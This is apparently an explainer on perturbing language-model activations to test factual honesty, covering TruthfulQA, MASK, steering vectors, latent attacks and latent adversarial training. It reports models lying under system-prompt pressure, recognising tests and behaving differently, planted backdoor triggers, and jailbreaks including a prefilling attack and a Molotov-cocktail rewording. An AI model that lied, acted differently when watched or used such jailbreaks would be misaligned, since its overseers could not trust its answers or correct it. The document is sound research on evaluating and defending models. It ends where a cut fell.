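# Latent-space perturbations as a stress test for factual honesty

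## Honesty, accuracy and refusal, and why evaluators disturb a model's internals

A latent perturbation is a deliberate change to the numbers a language model computes while processing a prompt. The researcher leaves the prompt unchanged, alters some of these numbers partway through the computation, and compares the resulting answer with the one the model would otherwise have given. Most researchers who do this want to know whether the model will still refuse a harmful request, such as one for help with a weapon. The same technique can test whether the model still answers factual questions truthfully.

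Even the best models still sometimes answer factual questions when they don't know the answer. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis put this guessing rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate varies widely between developers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the month before, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

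### How a transformer produces an answer

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (80 in Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023). In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation, or hidden state.

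A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It reads the vector, works out an update and adds the update to what was already there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If h_ℓ stands for a token's vector on entering layer ℓ, then

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ),

where f_ℓ is whatever the layer computes. (The layer also reads the vectors of earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out.) At the top of the stack the model turns the last token's vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should fall on "Paris". The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

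A researcher perturbs the model at layer ℓ by replacing h_ℓ with h_ℓ + δ, where δ is a vector the researcher chooses. Every later layer reads from the same residual stream, so the change can alter the final probabilities.

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, used activation patching, a closely related method that replaces some of a model's activations with those from a different run. They told the chat version of Llama 2 70B to lie about simple true-or-false statements, and it got about 2% of them right. They then ran the model with an instruction to be honest, stored the outputs of its attention heads, and copied those from five neighbouring layers into the lying run. The model now got 63% right, even though the instruction to lie was still in the prompt.

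A model that was guessing would score about 50%, not 2%. To get nearly all the statements wrong, a model must first distinguish the true ones from the false ones and then give the opposite answer. For this reason, Campbell and colleagues treated accuracy far below chance as the mark of dishonesty.

### One question, four answers

"Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" is a question from *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, a test that uses popular misconceptions. Coughing cannot stop a heart attack. A model might respond in any of these ways:

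| Response | What the model says when nobody presses it | Is the response true? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer: "No, it can't." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake: "Yes, it can." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie: "Yes, it can." | No | No | No |
| Refusal: "I can't help with medical questions." | No | It makes no claim | It makes no claim |

A model is accurate when what it says is true, and honest when what it says matches what it holds to be true, so far as anyone can measure that. Truthful behaviour means giving true answers to factual questions, which requires both knowledge and honesty, apart from luck. Refusal means declining the request.

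The mistake and the lie in the table are the same sentence, so a reader needs a second observation of the model, made under different conditions, to tell them apart. Refusal is much easier to measure because a reader can recognise it from the text alone, with no answer key and no theory of what the model believes. That may be part of why refusal became the usual measure of harmlessness in research on perturbations.

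Recent models sometimes lie in this sense. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) led it to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, the model recognised that the claim was false. It complied partly because it judged the requested text to be "low-harm".

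### What TruthfulQA measures

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues designed the questions to draw out imitative falsehoods, their term for false answers that a model gives because they were common in its training text. They wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, without testing these on the model first.

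An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore score separately whether an answer is informative. With its best prompt, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so nearly two thirds of its truthful answers were uninformative. The human participant was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%. Those results are long out of date, but the scoring rule still matters for perturbation studies, because a perturbation that merely made a model evasive would appear to make it more truthful.

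There is also a multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each of a set of true and false reference answers, and the score is the true answers' share of the total probability. Small shifts in these probabilities change the score, so a perturbation can move it without changing any answer the model would write.

Neither version separates knowledge from honesty. A model may output the claim that coughing stops heart attacks because it learned the myth, or because it is repeating a familiar phrase that it would correct in another setting. Lin and colleagues noted in 2021 that interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside models) gave no systematic way to decide whether a model "knows" an answer. So when an intervention raises a model's TruthfulQA score, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model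 became more honest, gained better access to its knowledge, or just became more cautious.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing second observation. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each is built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

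The evaluator tests the model on the proposition in two settings. In the first, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. For the poverty rate, the prompt might ask the model to draft a press statement for a client who needs the rate to look negligible. In the second, the evaluator asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no propositions, adds two indirect questions to check whether the answers are consistent. A second language model reads all the responses and records which version of the proposition, if any, each one commits to. A program then compares the records.

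Ren and colleagues write S for the model's statement under pressure and B for its belief, as measured by neutral questions. The model is lying if S ≠ B and it intends its audience to believe S. The evaluator does not test for that intention case by case, because the scenarios are meant to build it in, for example by asking for a press statement, which is written to be believed. Accuracy in MASK compares B, rather than S, with the facts. A model can therefore lie by saying something true, as when it believes that coughing stops heart attacks but denies this under pressure.

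Ren and colleagues use "belief" to mean an answer that a language model gives without pressure and that stays consistent across related questions. They leave aside whether a model believes things as a person does, and they record "no belief" where its answers conflict. They also exclude prompts that offer the model supposed new evidence, because such a prompt might change the model's belief rather than tempt the model to contradict it. Measuring honesty separately from accuracy turned out to matter, since among the models they tested, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest.

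Two checks suggest that the labels are reasonable, though far from perfect. Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous statement had been true, its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

MASK misses some dishonesty because it covers false statements but not the withholding of true ones, and it checks only one proposition per example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models often lie about something else in the same response. A language model that read whole transcripts frequently found lies in ones that MASK had labelled honest. Missed lies matter less when comparing models, because a real difference between two models will probably still show. Comparing one model with and without a perturbation is similar, except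 that the perturbation might only move the lie from the tested proposition to a neighbouring one, which would improve the score without making the model more honest.

MASK's headline score is one minus the share of lies, and a model that evades a question under pressure has not lied by MASK's definition. If the score rises after a perturbation, researchers need to check whether the model made more honest statements or just evaded more often. MASK can also fail to catch the kind of guessing that Artificial Analysis measures, because a model that makes up a different answer each time has no stable belief to contradict.

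MASK is still better than TruthfulQA for research on activations. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) chose it over TruthfulQA in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* because they wanted to test whether adding a vector to the residual stream would make a model state what it had already learned.

### Why evaluators test the internals

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that trying more prompts, without changing the activations, cannot establish how badly a model might behave because there are too many prompts to search. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different twenty-token strings, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 particles. Testing prompts therefore gives only a lower bound on how bad the model's worst behaviour is. If an evaluator tries ten thousand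 prompts and finds a bad answer, the worst behaviour is at least that bad. If all ten thousand answers are good, another prompt may still produce a bad one.

Che and colleagues borrow their response from safety engineering. Engineers design a building to withstand several times its expected load, and Che and colleagues similarly propose testing models under stresses beyond anything a user could type. An unforeseen prompt can cause a bad answer only through the activations it produces. By changing activations directly, an evaluator can produce many of these activations without finding the prompts that cause them. On this argument, a model that still behaves well has some margin against prompts that nobody has tried.

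Another reason to disturb a model's internals is that recent models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic figures in which internal readouts connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic has hardly estimated how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Good answers to test prompts are weaker evidence if the model answers differently when it suspects a test. Perturbing the activations does not hide the test, but it relies less on the wording of a prompt to bring out bad behaviour.

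The comparison with buildings is imperfect. Extra weight on a floor is more of what the floor already carries, but a vector added to the residual stream may put the model into a state that no prompt could produce, and a failure there may have no bearing on ordinary use. Che and colleagues measured whether the two kinds of failure correlate in models trained to forget hazardous biology or to refuse harmful requests. They did not test whether a model stays honest about what it knows.

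Two questions about honesty remain open. The first is whether truthful behaviour is more or less fragile than refusal under perturbations of the same kind and size. Refusal is a single behaviour that a model applies to many different requests, whereas each true answer depends on a separate fact. A perturbation could therefore disable refusal without affecting factual answers, or the reverse.

The other question is whether a model that withstands internal perturbation will also be honest in use. Developers can train directly for resistance to perturbation through latent adversarial training, in which the model learns to behave well while an adversary disturbs its activations. But users need a model that stays truthful when someone rewords the question, when the surrounding text is misleading, or when its instructions reward a false answer. The words in its prompt led Mythos 5.1 to write that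 the moon landing was faked, though nobody had perturbed its activations.

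## Ways to perturb hidden activations, and how large a push is needed

Researchers can perturb a hidden activation h by adding a vector δ, which can be random noise, a direction computed from two sets of examples, or the result of a search for the most damaging vector of a given length. The choice of δ can determine whether an answer passes the test, because a model may keep its answer under a large random perturbation but change it under a small one in a well-chosen direction.

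Suppose a model must answer "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" in one word, and it correctly answers "No" when its activations are not perturbed.

### Gaussian noise

To add Gaussian noise, the researcher draws a vector z of d independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where d is the number of entries in the activation. The researcher then scales z by a chosen amount σ:

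h' = h + σz.

When d is in the thousands, the length (L2 norm) of σz is close to σ√d on every draw. For example, it is about 6.4 when d = 4096 and σ = 0.1. The researcher therefore controls the size of the push, and only its direction is random. Researchers usually run the model many times with fresh noise and count how often the answer changes. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports a count of this kind, the flip rate, for honest and deceptive answers.

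Noise requires no labelled examples and no guess about how the model might fail, but most random directions do very little. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), random vectors the length of a typical steering vector made no visible difference to what GPT-2-XL wrote. Random vectors ten times as long changed the text but left it about as coherent as before.

### Steering vectors

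A steering vector v is usually the mean activation over one set of examples minus the mean over another. The researcher adds a multiple of it:

h' = h + c·v.

The coefficient c sets the strength of the push, and its sign decides which set the model moves toward.

Wang and Shu (2024), in *Trojan Activation Attack*, used this method to make chat models less truthful, among other things. They gave the same prompts to a chat model and to a "teacher" without safety training, such as the base version of Llama 2 7B, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over all the prompts. From the middle layers, they chose the one where the models differed most. They then tried a range of values for c, scoring each for its effect and for the fluency of the resulting text. If c is too small, the model behaves as before, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense.

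A vector built from two sets of examples captures everything that differs between them. A chat model differs from its base version in tone, response length and caution as well as truthfulness, so a vector built from the two may change all of these.

The amount a perturbation changes a model's next-token probabilities is a poor guide to its effect on content. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, a vector for anger changed GPT-2-XL's next-token probabilities less than a random vector did, but only the anger vector gave control over what the model wrote.

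### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An attack searches for the most damaging δ. In an untargeted attack, the researcher fixes a perturbation budget ε, the greatest length allowed, and looks for the δ that makes the good answer y as unlikely as possible:

maximise L(y; h + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. The standard search method is projected gradient descent, which works as follows:

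1. Start with δ at zero or at a small random value.
2. Run the model on h + δ and compute the loss on "No".
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move δ a small step that way.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

Perturbing the activations leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) clip every entry of the perturbed activation to the range found in the unperturbed activations of the same batch. They do this to reduce the risk of pushing the model into a state unrelated to the task.

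In a targeted attack, the researcher picks a bad answer ỹ, here "Yes", and makes it as likely as possible:

minimise L(ỹ; h + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The steps are the same except that δ moves down the gradient of the loss on "Yes". *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) combined the two aims in work on refusal, pushing the model toward a harmful completion and away from a harmless one.

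The difference between untargeted and targeted attacks matters when testing truthfulness. An untargeted attack on the answer "No" can succeed by making the model refuse, change the subject or write gibberish, none of which is a false answer. A successful targeted attack does produce a falsehood, but one the researcher chose in advance.

A per-prompt attack fits a separate δ to each question, while a universal attack fits a single δ to a set of questions by minimising their total loss. To do this, the researcher can add up the gradients from all the questions before each step. A steering vector is also universal, since the researcher computes it once and adds it to every prompt.

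### Layers, tokens and budgets

Researchers disagree about which layers to perturb. Casper and colleagues chose a relatively early layer (layer 3 of 24 in one text classifier). Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from attacking several layers together, and used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama 2 7B, each with its own perturbation budget. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked the intermediate layers one at a time to find the weakest.

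Attacks also differ in which tokens they perturb. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt tokens, because they trained the attacker and the model on different completions. Gu and colleagues added a perturbation before every new token the model wrote. The effects accumulated, so the model's probabilities drifted further from their undisturbed values as the answer went on. A one-word answer has far fewer tokens over which these effects can accumulate than a paragraph does.

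A perturbation budget of 5 means little by itself, because activations differ in length between layers and between models. Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al. chose their budgets by trying several values. Individual entries of the activation also vary by different amounts, so Casper et al. tried a distance measure that corrects for this, but it made no clear difference to their results.

Gu and colleagues avoid choosing a budget. They rescale each perturbation so that its entries have the same mean and standard deviation as those of the activation:

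δ' = μ(h) + σ(h)·(δ − μ(δ))/σ(δ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the entries of a vector. They report that without this step the model's output can degenerate. They also describe the resulting perturbations as small, but this is misleading. The squared length of a vector is d times the sum of its squared mean and its variance, so δ' is exactly as long as h. Adding a random vector of that length turns the activation by about 45 degrees and makes it about 40% longer.

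Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, change the direction of an activation without changing its length. They rotate h by an angle α toward a chosen direction:

h' = cos(α)·h + sin(α)·‖h‖·u,

where u is a vector of length one at right angles to h. The angle then serves as the budget. A turn of 10 degrees moves the activation by about 17% of its length in any layer of any model, which makes results easier to compare.

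### How large a push changes the answer

Before the softmax, the model gives each possible token a score called a logit. Let D be the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes", so that the model prefers the true answer as long as D is positive. The gradient of D with respect to the activation is a vector that shows how fast the gap changes in each direction, and g is its length. For a small push,

D(h + δ) ≈ D(h) + ∇D·δ.

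Pushing directly against the gradient reduces the gap D most efficiently. A push of length e in that direction lowers D by e·g, so the shortest push that brings D to zero has length D/g.

Only the part of a random push that lies along the gradient affects the gap. The squares of a random unit vector's d entries add up to one, and since no direction is favoured, each square averages 1/d. The vector's typical component along the gradient is therefore 1/√d in size. A random push of length e typically moves the gap by e·g/√d, so moving it by D typically takes a push of length √d·D/g. With d = 4096, that is 64 times the length of the best attack.

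In an invented example, the gap is 4, which makes "No" about 55 times as likely as "Yes". The gradient has length 0.5 and the activation has length 100.

| Length of push | Share of the activation's length | Typical change in gap, random direction | Chance that a random push flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.06 | Practically none |
| 100 | 100% | 0.8 | Less than one in a million |
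| 512 | 512% | 4 | About 16% |

An attack needs a push of length 8 to flip the answer. A random push of that length lowers the odds from 55 to 1 to about 51 to 1 on an unlucky draw. Even at length 512, a random push flips the answer only about one time in six, because half of random pushes widen the gap and many of the others fall short. A push that long is five times the length of the activation, so there is no reason to expect the first-order formula to hold.

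In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved the factor of √d, up to a constant, for linear classifiers and extended it to nonlinear ones whose decision boundary is nearly flat. Their estimates matched experiments on image classifiers. In the language model Llama 3.2 3B, Gu and colleagues found that the loss on the original response changed much more sharply along a gradient-based direction than along a random one.

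Perturbing several tokens further widens the difference between adversarial and random pushes. If a researcher pushes each of T tokens by length e, and the gap is equally sensitive to all of them, an attacker can choose pushes whose effects add up to T·e·g. Random pushes partly cancel, so their combined effect is typically √T·e·g/√d. The ratio of the adversarial effect to the random one is √(dT), or 256 for sixteen tokens.

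"Fragile" therefore means different things under noise and under attack. An answer is fragile under noise if most directions harm it somewhat, which usually means that the model barely preferred it. A single harmful direction among thousands is enough to make an answer fragile under attack. Results from one test cannot substitute for results from the other, and a claim that truthful answers are more robust than refusals means little unless it specifies the kind of push and its length.

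### Where the simple estimate goes wrong

The estimate assumes that the gap changes at a steady rate, but in real models it often does not. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually move the activation just after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The output hardly changes for much of the way, then switches quickly at a boundary. These boundaries are absent in untrained models and become sharper with training and model size. Inside a flat region the gradient is close to zero, so D/g can be very large even when the boundary is nearby, and an evaluator who relied on it would overestimate the model's safety margin.

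*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found errors in this direction. The study used 399 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly, with six rewrites of each from RUPBench, a published test set whose rewrites are meant to leave the task the same. The researchers recorded how each rewrite moved the activation of the prompt's last token halfway through the model, then used that movement and the gradient to predict whether the answer would change. The formula almost never predicted a flip, yet 193 of the 2,394 rewrites caused one. When used to rank rewrites by their risk of causing a flip, it scored 0.683, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The size of the original gap alone, with no information about the rewrite, scored 0.869. The study looked at only one token in one layer, and a rewrite affects many tokens, so the result does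 not rule out a better version of the estimate. It does suggest that researchers should search for the smallest push that flips the answer instead of relying on the formula.

The final hidden state is an exception. Each logit is a weighted sum of its entries, so the gap changes at a constant rate and D/g is exact. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) defines a safety margin at this point as the largest disturbance that leaves the next-token prediction acceptably close to the original. Because there are no later layers for such a push to affect, it tests how stable the prediction is but reveals very little about how the model computed it.

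Many perturbations fall between the best attack and pure noise. Fawzi and colleagues showed that an attacker who can search only within m randomly chosen dimensions out of d needs a push about √(d/m) times the minimum. With 1% of the dimensions, that is a factor of 10. Directions that carry meaning also have more effect than random ones. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that from layer 3 of GPT-2 onward, the loss is more sensitive along the difference between two real activations than along a random direction.

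Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this in six newer models by rotating the activation until the output changed by a set amount. Sensitivity differed by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. The models responded more strongly to directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two, but the difference was small. The fitted curves imply that an equal mixture of two equally potent directions must be about 5% larger than either one alone to change the output as much. This is still some evidence that models damp disturbances that don't correspond to any one concept, which would help them withstand noise.

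Comparing models takes more care, because one model's logits may be larger overall than another's. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures how much pressure in a prompt, such as an appeal to authority, shrinks the logit gap between true and false answers. The gap appeared to shrink by 2.67 logits more in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. But the tuned models' gaps were also spread 3.9 times as widely, and after correcting for this the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The tuned models changed their answers less often because they started with larger gaps. The ratio D/g is useful here because multiplying all of a model's logits by the same number scales D and g equally, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

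### How much of the output an attacker can dictate

A large enough attack can make a model produce almost any output. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) reported an early measurement of this, which Stanislav Fort expanded in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (2025). In the later paper, Fort perturbed the first few tokens of a text just after the embedding layer, where the model turns tokens into vectors. An optimiser had 300 steps to find a perturbation that made the model produce a target string of random tokens. Fort limited the number of tokens the attacker could alter but not the size of the perturbation.

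The longest string an attacker could dictate, judged by a 50% success rate, grew in proportion to the number of tokens under attack:

t_max = κ·a,

where a is the number of attacked tokens and κ depends on the model. Across eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, κ ranged from about 24 to 128. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, control of one token's activation was enough to dictate about 120 tokens of output, and control of eight was enough for about 900. Replacing the words of the prompt was far weaker. In the smallest Pythia model, an attacker had to replace about eight input tokens to dictate a single output token.

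These models are small and old, but Fort's explanation for the result suggests that larger models are no safer. An activation contains many more numbers than it takes to specify a word. In the Pythia models, 15 to 24 of these numbers were enough to dictate each token. If that rate held at d = 4096, an attacker could dictate roughly 170 to 280 tokens by perturbing the activation of one token, which is longer than most factual answers.

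This makes answer forcing a danger for any test of honesty. Fort got a model to complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle" by changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in one token's activation. That doesn't show that the model believed the answer or tended to lie about arithmetic. The same kind of attack can make a model say that coughing stops heart attacks, which is equally poor evidence of dishonesty and looks more meaningful only because people believe that falsehood. Evaluators therefore need controls to show that a perturbation has changed the model's willingness to tell the truth and has not just forced a particular answer.

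Universal perturbations are less prone to this problem. Fort also searched for one perturbation that would make several texts each continue with a different random string. The attacker could dictate about 124 tokens for one text, 71 each for two, 34 each for four and 17 each for eight. At this rate, a perturbation of one token shared among several hundred questions could not dictate even one arbitrary token for each. The protection disappears if every question has the same false answer, such as "Yes", because the perturbation then has to supply only that answer.

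### Likelihood as a measure of sensitivity

Counting changed answers is a coarse measure because it misses answers that nearly changed. Gu and colleagues use a finer measure in their Activation Steering Attack, which adds the rescaled perturbations described above. They developed the attack to test refusals, which it often broke, but it also works for measurement.

The evaluator first lets the undisturbed model answer the prompt x and keeps its response y. The evaluator then perturbs the activations and computes how likely the model now is to produce exactly the same response. The score is the negative log-likelihood,

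L(x, y) = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t),

which adds up, over all the tokens of the response, the negative logarithm of the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The rise in L under perturbation shows how sensitive the response is. Because y is the model's own response, the evaluator doesn't have to write a target for the attack, and can use the same procedure on every model and prompt.

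The formula isn't specific to refusal, so an evaluator could apply it unchanged to factual answers. If a perturbation lowers the probability of the correct answer, "No", from 95% to 60%, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.51. The model would still usually answer correctly, so a count of changed answers might miss the drop in probability that the score measures.

The score also rises when the model's answer changes but remains true, for example from "No, it can't" to "Coughing won't help". Gu and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether a response had become harmful, and a test of truthfulness would likewise need an answer key. A simple improvement is to score a false answer as well. For one-word answers, the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No" equals the logit gap D, so the evaluator can see whether the perturbation favoured the false answer or only disturbed the wording.

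Gu and colleagues also describe a gradient-based version that replaces the noise with the sign of each entry in the gradient of the loss on a chosen text. Their published formula adds this vector to the activation, which to first order makes the chosen text less likely. An evaluator trying to push a model toward a particular false answer would therefore need to subtract the vector.

Gu and colleagues' headline measure of success also needs adjusting, because it counts a prompt as broken if the attack succeeds in at least one layer. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers. If noise changed an answer 5% of the time in each layer, independently, about three quarters of answers would count as broken. They also report the success rate for each layer separately, which avoids this inflation.

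The score is a sum over tokens, so a thirty-word refusal will usually show a larger rise than a one-word fact, even if each word is equally stable. Comparisons between the two should use the average score per token, or score only the token that determines the answer.

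## Latent adversarial training and what it has been used to protect

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's activations during training and teaches the model to behave as intended anyway. For example, if a small perturbation makes a model give a false answer, a developer can use LAT to train it to answer truthfully despite the perturbation. Researchers have used LAT mostly to protect refusals, but also to remove hidden triggers and make models forget dangerous knowledge. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that uses LAT to train a model for honesty and then measures whether the model became more honest.

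### From the Surgeon to a training objective

Latent adversarial training grew partly out of a worry that a model might deceive its developers by behaving well when it detects that it is being trained, then behaving badly in use. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to handle them, but some triggers may be impossible to find. A standard example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem, because developers would have to solve the problem to write that input.

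One early proposal introduced an adversary, the Surgeon, that alters the internal state of the model being trained, the Agent. The Surgeon only has to find the place in the network that switches the bad behaviour on, so it doesn't need the solution. Training then penalises the Agent for what it does next. The Surgeon could not alter the last few layers, where it could write the bad output itself, and there were limits on how many activations it could change and by how much. According to the proposal, the method would come too late for a model that was already robustly deceptive, since the Surgeon might no longer be able to find the switch.

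Casper and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for posts on the idea, written between 2019 and 2022. Other researchers had been training image classifiers against perturbed hidden layers since 2018, mainly to protect them from small changes to pixels. Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models from failures that the developer had not foreseen. Their objective is

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L(g_θ(f_θ(x_i) + δ_i), y_i),

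where θ stands for the model's weights, f_θ for the layers up to the point of attack, g_θ for the remaining layers, x_i for a prompt and y_i for its good answer. The inner part is an untargeted attack, and the outer part finds weights that keep the loss low despite it.

Casper and colleagues want a model that copes with differences between development and use, such as a new kind of attack or a rare event. They say explicitly that they are not defending against someone who can edit activations. Resistance to the latent attack is therefore only a means, and the result that matters is how the model behaves on new inputs.

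### The training loop

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts, each with a good answer, and run the model up to the layer under attack.
2. Hold the weights fixed and use projected gradient descent to find the most damaging perturbation for each prompt.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights so that the good answers become more likely despite them.
4. Discard the perturbations and start again with a new batch, because attacks that worked on the old weights may fail on the new ones.

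After training, the model runs without any perturbation, and only its weights are different.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, take 16 attack steps and then 4 weight updates on each batch, with a budget of 6. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes nearly the same procedure, repeated 500 times. The exact budget may matter little, since Merzouk and colleagues found that raising it above 1 added progressively less protection. When they attacked one layer at a time, they got the best results from layers 8 to 16 of Qwen3-8B, which are deeper than the early layers Casper and colleagues favoured.

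### What untargeted training achieved

Casper and colleagues first planted trojans in their models. A trojan is a hidden rule that links a trigger to a wrong response. They then trained the models further on clean data with one of three methods: LAT, adversarial training on the inputs, or random latent noise of the same size as the LAT perturbations. For text, they attacked the token embeddings instead of the words.

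They compared the methods by plotting many versions of each model's performance on ordinary data against its performance under attack. The Pareto frontier is the curve formed by the versions that no other version beats on both measures, and a larger area under it means better trade-offs. On ImageNet photographs, LAT increased this area 68% more than input-space training did, measured on 18 kinds of attack absent from training. It had the same advantage in removing trojans triggered by a patch of pixels, but only a 1.5% advantage for trojans triggered by natural features of the image.

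The gains in text classification were far smaller. The classifier had to decide whether a passage described someone being injured. LAT improved the area 1.1% more than embedding-space training for attacks written by people and 1.0% more for trojans. Each trojan, the closest thing in the study to a false belief, was a single mislabelled sentence repeated 250 times in the training data, such as a report of an accident with no survivors labelled as containing no injury. If LAT is only about 1% better at removing these planted errors, its success with images is weak evidence that it would correct factual mistakes.

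Training sometimes strengthened the trojans. In Llama 2 7B Chat, each trigger was a keyword, such as "alpha", that led the model to produce a memorised nonsense sentence. In some configurations, all three methods, including LAT, made the model more likely to produce that sentence. LAT also removed the same trojans better than embedding-space training on one dataset and worse on another. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can therefore make the problem worse by training the model to be robust.

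### Targeted training with good and bad answers

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a specific bad answer to aim for. Each training example has a prompt x, a good answer y and a bad answer ỹ. The adversary chooses δ to minimise

−log P(ỹ) − log(1 − P(y)),

and training then adjusts the weights to minimise

−log P(y) − log(1 − P(ỹ)) + L_benign,

with the perturbation still in place for the first two terms.

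The attack helps because it lets a model learn from questions it already answers correctly. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 95% and "Yes" 3% when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The first two terms of the loss add up to about 0.08, so there is little left for training to improve. If the attack moves the probabilities to 10% and 85%, the sum of those terms rises to 4.2, which gives training much more to correct.

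The last term, L_benign, limits side effects by penalising the model for drifting from its old behaviour on harmless prompts, with no perturbation applied. For Llama 2, the researchers trained on ordinary helpful answers. For Llama 3, they penalised the difference between the new and old models' next-token probabilities, which generally preserved the model's abilities better.

For their refusal experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues had one model write harmful requests, a second write compliant answers and a third write refusals. The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model from 2024, were as follows:

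| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of prefilling attacks | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| Success of optimised suffixes (GCG) | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Success of requests reworded by another model (PAIR) | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |

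In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is how", and lets the model continue. Ordinary refusal training had already reduced the attack's success rate from 0.488 to 0.135, so only the further drop to 0.068 can be due to the adversarial attacks used in training. The published Llama 3 results don't separate the effect of attacking the embeddings from that of attacking the deeper layers. Manual testing still found prompts that got past the model's refusals, including a request for the history of Molotov cocktails that ended by asking how to make one.

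Targeted LAT was much better at removing hidden triggers than untargeted LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful help after a secret keyword. A separate model scored the responses, with higher scores being safer. For the keyword "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the score was −10.1 at first, −4.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.5 after the same training with LAT. For another keyword, preference training alone strengthened the trigger, and LAT reversed this. The researchers did not use the keywords but knew roughly what bad behaviour to look for, and someone training for honesty would likewise have to know what kind of lie to expect.

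### How the training changes refusal inside the model

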